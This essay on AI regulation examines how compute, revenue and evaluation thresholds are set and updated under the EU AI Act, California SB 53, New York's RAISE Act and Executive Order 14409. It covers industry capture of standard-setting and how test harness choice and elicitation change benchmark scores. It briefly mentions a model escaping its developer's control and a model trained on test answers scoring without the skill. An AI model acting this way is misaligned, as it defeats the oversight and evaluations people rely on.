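# Private standard-setting for AI capability thresholds, and how companies can capture it

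## What an AI threshold is and who sets it now

In AI regulation, a threshold is the level of a measured quantity at which a system or developer becomes subject to specified duties. The quantity may be the amount of computation used to develop a model, the model's score on a test, or the developer's revenue. For the few developers near a threshold, where it is set determines whether they must publish safety plans, report accidents, or let a government examine a model before release.

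A hypothetical company plans to release a new model in Europe and throughout the United States in November 2026, and its lawyers have to work out which duties apply. The main training run took 8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a later round of reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) took another 4 × 10^25. The company earned $450 million in 2025 and will earn about $600 million in 2026.

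The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and the model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 is twelve times that. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so counts as one with "systemic risk". The company must then evaluate the model, attack it in tests, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents to the European Commission and guard against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). It may still contest the presumption, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

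California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, and neither training run reaches it alone. But the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The company is therefore a "frontier developer" and must publish a short transparency report with the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. The heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, so the company avoids them until 1 January 2027. Its 2026 revenue then becomes the relevant figure, making it a "large frontier developer" without any change to the model. New York's law takes effect the same day, according to the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as does Illinois's, according to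 a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The federal government has a line too, and the lawyers cannot look it up, because it is classified. The company has to ask.

### What the lines measure

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A compute threshold is a set number of operations used to train a model, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that this kind of threshold is practical because developers can count compute and estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can verify the count. Its weakness is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

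An evaluation threshold is defined by a result on tests of what a model can do, such as the share of a set of hacking tasks it completes. It measures danger more directly, but nobody can apply it until there is a model to test, and the result depends on how hard the testers work to get the model's best performance.

A company-size threshold, usually a level of revenue, picks out the firms that can afford to comply. It does not measure how dangerous a model is. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. New York's legislators then replaced a compute-based definition of a "large" developer with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

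A law's coverage depends on whether a model must meet all of these measures or just one. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares two versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations *or* if it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute, so coverage would have widened as algorithms improved. The final version dropped the second test and required a model to pass the compute threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train, so coverage would have narrowed as computing got cheaper.

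Thresholds also differ in what happens once a model crosses them. Those in the example above trigger scrutiny, meaning that the developer publishes, reports, tests or grants access, and may then release the model. A threshold that forbids release is much more restrictive. It gives a company far more reason to fight over the number, because setting it too low would keep a product off the market rather than just require some extra reports. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* falls between the two. Under it, a large frontier developer may not deploy a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of its share of the regulator's costs. A company can meet these conditions by filing and paying, whatever the model can do.

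### Who draws the lines today

| Instrument | Who sets the line | Where it lies | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU legislators; the Commission can amend it | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California SB 53 | State legislature | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency report; for large developers, a public safety framework |
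| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | State legislature | Same two figures | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | State legislature | Same two figures | Similar, with yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| Companies' safety frameworks | Each developer | Capability levels of its own choosing | Whatever the framework promises |
| Executive Order 14409 | Director of the National Security Agency | Classified cyber benchmark | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |

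The three states' statutes give the same figures. Illinois's appear in the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the law firm Crowell & Moring repeats them in its note on the signed act, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

The 10^26 figure predates all three laws. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used it as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce wrote a fuller technical definition. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the figure is now in three state codes. According to Crowell & Moring, only a handful of models exceed it, though analysts project that about 30 will by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

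The European threshold also works differently in law. Crossing 10^25 operations creates a presumption that the developer can try to rebut, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the American state laws, compute alone determines whether a model is covered, so a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations is outside them however dangerous it proves. California's legislators acknowledged this gap when they wrote that models from behind the frontier may one day need additional legislation.

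The states defined the harm but left the evaluation thresholds to the companies. A "catastrophic risk" is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as expert-level help with a weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. Each large developer must publish a framework that defines its own capability thresholds, meaning how capable a model must be before it poses that risk, and must then comply with the framework. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to do so and $3 million for each later one. A developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that commits to a strict threshold therefore takes on legal risk that a company with a loose one avoids. On the day the Illinois House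 passed SB 315, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit the three states' laws, according to Crowell & Moring.

### Executive Order 14409 and its classified line

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can conduct cyber operations, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (Section 3, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The group included the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, an intelligence agency within the military) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. The order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, after consultation with other officials. Commentators have read this phrase in two ways. *Trump signs AI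 executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, in Tom's Hardware, says the NSA sets the threshold, while *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) says the director makes the final decision on whether a given model crosses it.

The process has three steps for a developer, all voluntary. The developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. The 30 days run up to the partners' access, which may come well before public release. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The signed order states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory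 licensing or preclearance.

The White House announced that it had met the August 1 deadline for the framework but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to reveal the results of a review, or even that one took place, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

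There is a real argument for some of this secrecy. Hickok, a critic of the order, grants that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Semafor's column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the reviews mainly give the government a head start on what is coming, which it would want to keep private anyway. But these are stronger reasons to hide the test than to hide the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls, where for decades officials published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that triggered review but kept their assessment methods classified. She proposes the same split for AI, with a public compute or capability screen before the secret tests. Without a public screen, smaller companies and outside researchers cannot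 know where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it evenly.

The order also has gaps in coverage. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order's text limits the benchmark to cyber capabilities, so a model that could help build a biological weapon but is poor at hacking would not qualify.

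The arrangement may not be fully voluntary in practice. De Mooy recounts that during the eight weeks officials spent writing the framework, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 with access restricted for two weeks. She suspects that the companies cooperated because resisting looked worse for them.

### Private rulemaking and capture

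In private rulemaking, a body outside government writes the rules, which may be voluntary or made binding by law. The state laws already make some private rules binding, since they hold each large developer to the capability thresholds it sets for itself.

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. The recurring example in the AI debate is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes as an industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street.

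The supervisor is the government agency that approves, changes or rejects an SRO's proposals. FINRA's supervisor is the Securities and Exchange Commission. A supervisor needs enough expertise of its own to check a proposed number. If it has none, the SRO makes the final decision in practice, even if the statute gives that power to the supervisor.

Capture occurs when those a rule regulates influence whoever writes it, so that the rule serves their interest over the public's. A small change to a threshold can be enough to do this. If a developer plans a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, raising the threshold from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 exempts that model from the law entirely, and the change can pass for technical maintenance. The change might even be correct, if models of that size have turned out to be harmless, so a revision that suits the industry does not by itself prove capture. Somebody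 has to examine the reasons for it. Large firms may also prefer a threshold that is too low, if the duties burden smaller rivals more.

Who should set the thresholds became an urgent question in the summer of 2026. Congress had several bills before it but had enacted none, and Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, later reported that this was still the case. The EU was relying on a compute figure from 2023 that the Commission had not committed to update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Companies had learned from the shutdown of Anthropic's models that Washington could act without a published threshold. In July Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body modeled on FINRA, with government backing and a majority of independent experts on its board. The body would itself define the benchmarks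 that identify frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first, but later they might have to pass the body's tests to deploy in the United States. The threshold for scrutiny would then become one that could block release. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, TechCentral reported. Later that month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* judged that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a regulator like FINRA.

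## Setting a compute threshold and keeping it current

A body that takes over a compute threshold has to decide what counts as training compute before it can choose a number. If the counting rule is loose, two developers can run the same training job and report totals on opposite sides of 10^26.

### Counting the operations

Most estimates start from a rule of thumb, C = 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about two of these, one multiplication and one addition, to make a prediction. The training software uses about four more to work backward through the network and find out how each parameter should change.

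Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and reported that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the total Meta reported. That is almost four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's.

A second method starts from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, discusses the strengths and limits of both methods. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the hours they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. At about 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40 percent of peak speed, the total is 4.4 × 10^25 operations, some 16 percent above the first estimate.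 Failed stretches of training may explain part of the gap, since they use up chip-hours without adding to N or D. The gap makes no difference to Llama's legal position, but one of the same size would decide whether California's law applies to a model planned at 9 × 10^25.

The rule also needs care with "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct count uses the 37 billion and gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

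### What the formula leaves out

C = 6ND describes one pass of training over a fixed body of text, but developers now do much more than that. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and the developer adjusts it based on how well those attempts turned out. Producing each token of an attempt takes about 2N operations, before any training on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write that when governments first proposed compute thresholds, people usually assumed that training after the initial run took about 1 percent of the total compute. By mid-2025, industry observers put it at 10 to 20 percent and expected it to rise. For the hypothetical company in the previous section, it is a third of the total.

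Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, can matter more. Suppose a developer has a large model with 2 trillion active parameters write 5 trillion tokens, using 2 × 10^25 operations. It then trains a model of 100 billion parameters on this text, using another 3 × 10^24. Training a small model on a larger one's output is called distillation, and the small model can come close to the large one on the tasks the text covers. The small model's training run is under a third of the EU's threshold, but the total is more than twice the threshold if the count includes generating the text.

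The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data toward its threshold, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. California's statute does not mention synthetic data, so a developer there could reasonably leave that compute out.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list further cases that a counting rule must settle:

- Training runs often fail partway and restart from an earlier saved copy. The repeated work may or may not count.
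- A developer may apply an experimental technique that uses a lot of compute and improves nothing.
- A future model might keep learning after release, in which case all the compute that runs it could become training compute.
- A covered model might discover a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold.

They accept that a regulator could answer each of these questions. But they worry that states would answer them differently, and that companies would arrange their training to stay just below the threshold, which would push regulators into costly audits. These concerns seem right for models near the threshold and less important for the rest. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, reply that compute varies by orders of magnitude, so most developers will know which side of the threshold they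 are on.

A counting rule must also assign responsibility when one company modifies another's model. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the second company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, one-third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so a company could use more compute than the EU's threshold to modify the model without becoming its provider.

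The training count leaves out compute used when the model runs. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performed better the longer it worked on a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding, though its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26 operations. They add that a developer can run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel on one task, and that a regulator has no good reason to assume such a system is safer than one large model. Arnold and Bernardo agree that more running time gives better results, but they note that when running time is equal, the model with more training compute still tends to do better. Training compute therefore still helps to rank models at equal running time, but it is no longer enough on its own to put an upper limit on what a model can do.

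### Choosing the number

Training compute predicts general ability fairly well. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, says that performance corresponds to training compute "with occasional surprising leaps". Because large training runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold also spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls training compute the most suitable metric currently available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve further scrutiny.

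Training compute predicts specific dangers badly. A model that designs proteins can be dangerous at a scale where a chatbot is harmless, so President Biden's 2023 order set a second threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticizes the AI Act's thresholds as one-dimensional and as a departure from the law's original technology-neutral approach. The Act partly remedies this by having the Commission consider the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, test results and the number of users, among other things, when it designates a model individually.

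No one has derived the 10^26 threshold from evidence about harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the machine-learning literature to suggest that models above it are particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, mostly defended the figure as a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4. Arnold and Bernardo compare the figure to a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which is no less arbitrary than 66. That comparison works if crossing the threshold only brings closer scrutiny, as Pistillo and colleagues recommend, but it would be a poor defense of a threshold that kept a product off the market.

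In practice, a rule-writer starts by listing the models it wants to cover and those it does not, then estimates the compute of each and looks for a gap between the two groups. The threshold should sit in that gap, far enough from both groups that a 16 percent measurement error does not change which models are covered. It must also leave the regulator with a manageable caseload.

### Why "updating" can mean up or down

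Suppose the body sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and that this is correct at the time. Better algorithms will then let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency improves g-fold each year, a capability that first took C0 operations takes C0/g^t after t years. Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites growth of four to five times a year over the previous decade.

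To keep covering every model as capable as today's 10^26 model, a regulator must lower the threshold as algorithms improve. To cover only the leaders, it must raise the threshold as training runs grow. The table starts from 10^26 and assumes the leaders' training compute grows fivefold each year.

| Years later | Same capability, g = 3 | Same capability, g = 6 | Leaders only | Gap between the two aims at g = 3 |
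|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 15-fold |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 225-fold |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 3,375-fold |

The columns serve different purposes, so no technical expert can say which is correct. The threshold should fall if the worry is that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because that help is just as dangerous when twenty companies offer it as when one does. If the worry is instead about abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise to focus attention on the newest and largest models. Someone has to choose between these purposes before handing the number to technicians, or the technicians will make the choice themselves.

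A fixed threshold eventually misses capable models while covering others that are far behind the leaders. After two years at g = 3, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations can do what takes 9 × 10^26 today, but the law does not cover it. By then the law also covers models that use a twenty-fifth of the leaders' compute. Arnold and Bernardo call errors in both directions at once "a truly unfortunate, but entirely plausible, result".

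The value of g is uncertain. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about 4. A g of 6 is a little above the top of Epoch's range. Even within that range, the compute needed after two years for a capability that once took 10^26 varies almost ninefold, from 3.6 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^25.

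Both estimates are old for this field and predate most of the growth in reinforcement learning. Epoch's figure also measures how well models predict text, which may not improve at the same rate as their skill at hacking or biology. The estimates would be very different if they included gains from computation at run time. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, likened the o1 approach to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. A body that updates a threshold by formula would have to specify which capability its g refers to and measure that capability.

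### How many models each threshold would cover

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models above several compute thresholds through 2028. They projected that the compute available for AI would grow at a median of 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 40 percent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The counts for fixed thresholds include all models released by the end of each year, while the last column includes only that year's new models.

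| Year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

Under a fixed threshold, the number of new models covered each year keeps growing. Subtracting each year's median total from the next year's gives roughly 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. Under the frontier-relative threshold, the number stays near 15 a year.

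This matters for a small regulator. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers were about to begin in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If, for illustration, each review took four people three months, the unit could review 36 models a year and would fall behind in 2027.

The forecast is less certain than its intervals suggest, although the direction of growth is much better supported than any single figure in the table. Kumar and Manning checked the forecast against the record for 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside their 90 percent range. But they had fitted the forecast to data from those same years, so this is a weak test. Their database includes only "notable" models, which biases the medians downward, though less near the frontier. They also counted models worldwide, including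 Chinese ones that may never reach the European or American market, which could make the counts too high for those markets. The projection for 10^26 cited in the previous section, about 30 models by 2027, is near the bottom of their interval for that year.

### Rules for changing the number

The simplest rule is a fixed number that only the legislature can change. Companies can plan for it, and nobody can change it quietly. But it goes out of date at the rates worked out above, and stays out of date until the legislature finds time to update it.

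A statute could avoid the wait by using a formula, such as setting the threshold at 10^26/3^t or tying it to a published index of training efficiency. But errors compound. If the law assumes g = 3 and it is actually 6, the threshold is four times too high after two years and 32 times too high after five. The $100 million cost floor in SB 1047's final version was a formula of sorts, since it would have raised the effective threshold without anyone deciding to raise it, though only a new statute could have changed the dollar figure.

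Kumar and Manning describe how a threshold tied to the largest run might work. At the start of each quarter, the regulator finds the largest existing model and covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. This keeps the caseload steady, but it makes each company's duties depend on what its rivals do. If the largest run so far is 5 × 10^26, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a competitor then completes a run of 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 the next quarter. A new model of 2 × 10^26, which would have been covered the quarter before, is now exempt although it is no safer. The regulator also needs a reliable figure for the largest run, which its developer may prefer to keep secret.

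Periodic review puts people back in charge of the threshold. If the body can tolerate a threshold that is off by a factor of d, and compute grows by a factor of g each year, it must review the threshold every log d / log g years. With d = 3, this is once a year at g = 3 and about every seven months at g = 6. If the threshold follows the leaders and their compute grows fivefold a year, it needs a review about every eight months. A three-year cycle would let it fall behind them by a factor of 125.

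Arnold and Bernardo see three obstacles to this kind of updating: companies fear surprises, legislators fear that an agency will expand its authority, and the agency may lack expertise. They recommend a fixed schedule with notice and public comment, the ability to act between reviews, a named updater with enough resources, and a purpose clause that limits what an update may do. Their sample clause would confine updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain "or materially and substantially increase the risk of harm X". Because the first condition supports raising the threshold and the second supports lowering it, an updater could justify either change. To constrain the updater, the clause should use only one condition or set two thresholds with different duties.

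Expiry is the strictest option. The number lapses on a set date unless someone adopts it again, and everything then depends on what replaces it. If the duties simply end, companies that dislike them gain by delaying the decision. If a stricter number takes effect, the same companies have a reason to help finish the review on time. SB 1047 took a middle course. A state agency was to set the compute figure from January 2027, and the old figure would have stayed in force until it did. (Arnold and Bernardo write that the bill's final draft had no updating apart from an inflation adjustment, but the text quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* includes this power.)

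Of these options, a yearly review with a single stated purpose and a strict fallback looks the most practical for a body with enough staff. A formula can serve as the fallback, since it would have to work for only a few months.

### What the EU and California have done

In the EU, Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states' Council objects within three months, or six if they extend the period. The article sets no schedule and requires amendments only "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It lists improved algorithms and more efficient hardware as developments that might call for one. The Act does not specify whether the threshold should track a constant level of capability, in which case better algorithms are a reason to lower it, or cover only the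 leading companies, in which case more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because it brings more companies above the threshold.

The European Commission can move faster through guidance, which does not require a delegated act. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address a related question, which models count as general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison, records that the consultation draft proposed 10^22 operations as an indication. The final version raised this to 10^23 within a few months. Guidance cannot change the 10^25 figure, which is in the Act itself, but it can change what goes into the count. For some models, including or excluding synthetic data has much the same effect as moving the threshold.

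By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had amended the 10^25 threshold, although Bertuzzi reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July, mainly postponed duties for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that it left the existing duties for general-purpose models in place. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission has been able to fine those models' providers since 2 August. The Commission is therefore enforcing a threshold set when the largest models were trained with only a few times that much compute.

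California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess each year whether the law's definitions need to change and to send recommendations to the legislature, which alone can change them. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the 10^26 threshold was still in force in December 2026. The statute's stated purpose is for the definition of a frontier model to apply to models at the frontier of AI development. Read literally, this means the threshold should rise, reaching 2.5 × 10^27 within two years if the leading developers' training runs grow fivefold each year. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not depend on how a model compares with its rivals, so a department that follows the stated purpose could recommend exempting models able to cause catastrophic harm. A change in California would also leave the matching figures in New York's and Illinois's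 laws unchanged.

### Using the company's size instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of this by regulating companies instead of individual models. Their sample text covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The developer would have duties for everything it does at the frontier, including guarding algorithmic secrets and vetting employees, which rules about individual models do not cover. Nobody would have to decide whether synthetic data counts, or when a modified model becomes a new one. They also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the technology, so the spending threshold would need updating less often.

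A spending test would cover different companies from the revenue test in the three state laws. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no revenue is exempt from the heavier state duties however large its model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it.

They anticipate that a company might split its research among subsidiaries to keep each one below $1 billion. Courts and regulators already deal with this in banking, bankruptcy and labor law by treating companies under common control as one, and with so few frontier developers an attempt would be easy to spot. It seems harder to police how a company classifies its spending. Their definition covers work aimed at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a large technology company would have some freedom in deciding which of its engineers' salaries count. A spending threshold would therefore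 replace arguments over which computing operations to count with arguments over accounting.

The more serious objection is that small developers may become dangerous. If algorithms keep improving, a company that spends $50 million may eventually train a model that gives real help with a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, but they maintain that the leading companies would still need their own rules. That is a fair defense of a company-size threshold as one part of a system, though it leaves open who would oversee the companies below the threshold.

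Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute for now, combined with other measures, including capability tests. They argue that the special problems of these models come from the models themselves, while the companies that make them vary a great deal. Ball and Ramakrishnan also allow for combinations, such as a law that applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spends above a set amount. The states' heavier duties already work much like this, but use revenue instead of spending. Such a rule spares small companies, but it has the weaknesses of both measures, because a developer that falls below either number is exempt.

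## Setting an evaluation threshold and keeping it current

An evaluation threshold can catch small, efficient models that a compute threshold misses. But a score means little until someone decides which tasks to use, how hard the testers should try, what counts as success and which run counts. Hacking is a good domain for studying those decisions because it is the one that Executive Order 14409 covers and the one in which OpenAI first placed a model at the top level of its own scale.

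### From a harm to a set of tasks

The rule-writer first names a harm. OpenAI's voluntary policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three state laws start far lower, at just over 50 people or $1 billion.

The model must also add to the danger, which has to be measured against a baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. One biology threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a similar voluntary framework, uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. These dates need to stay fixed. If the baseline moved forward every year, each new model would add only a little to the danger posed by the last one, and models could become very dangerous over time without any of them crossing the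 threshold.

The next step is to describe the capability that would enable the harm. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It can reach the Critical level by finding unknown flaws and building working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Neither description contains a number, so testers have to decide what "reasonably" and "many" mean. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High threshold vague and rightly objects that AI might massively boost human hackers before it automates their work. To measure such a boost, testers would need an experiment in which some people attack a system with the model's help and others attack it without.

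The testers then need tasks that represent the capability. A common choice is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves a hidden string of text. Software can run and score these exercises cheaply. But someone planted each flaw for the player to find, and usually nobody is defending the system, so a high score is weak evidence that a model could break into a bank. A simulated company network with active defenders gives better evidence but costs much more. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes this trade-off more generally in its *Frontier Capability Assessments Technical Report* (2025), which says that evaluations vary greatly in the resources they take and the strength of the evidence they give.

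The tasks also have to be kept from developers, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the skill. The main results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, for example, come from a "semi-private" set of puzzle games that the organization does not publish. The set is only partly secret, because the testers must send the games to a developer's servers to run its model on them. A hacking test run this way would expose some tasks to the developer each time, so the body would need a stock of unused ones.

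### How hard the testers try

Elicitation, the effort that goes into getting a model's best performance, can greatly change its score. ARC-AGI-3 tests skill at unfamiliar games, not hacking, but it measures this effect unusually cleanly. ARC Prize tested the same model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses, which are programs that present tasks to a model and carry out its moves. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. Its best score was 99.9 percent, at a lower cost, with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

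ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness. Scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 percent with the Adapter harness. If this had been a safety test with a cut-off of 70 percent, the choice of harness alone would have determined whether Astra crossed it.

OpenAI had already argued for its own settings in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the two features raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison between companies, and it seems right for that purpose. But a safety threshold should reflect what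 a capable attacker could get from the model, and an attacker will use whatever settings work best. The body should therefore test with the most effective harness anyone has found, including the developer's own, even though a developer has less reason to volunteer it when a high score brings duties.

Changing the harness also undermines comparisons over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. A standards body that switches harnesses has to retest some older models to tell how much of a rise in scores comes from better models.

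A test that allows one attempt per task may badly understate the danger, because a hacker can often keep trying and can see when an attack has worked. A model that breaks into a system in 10 percent of independent attempts has about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9^20).

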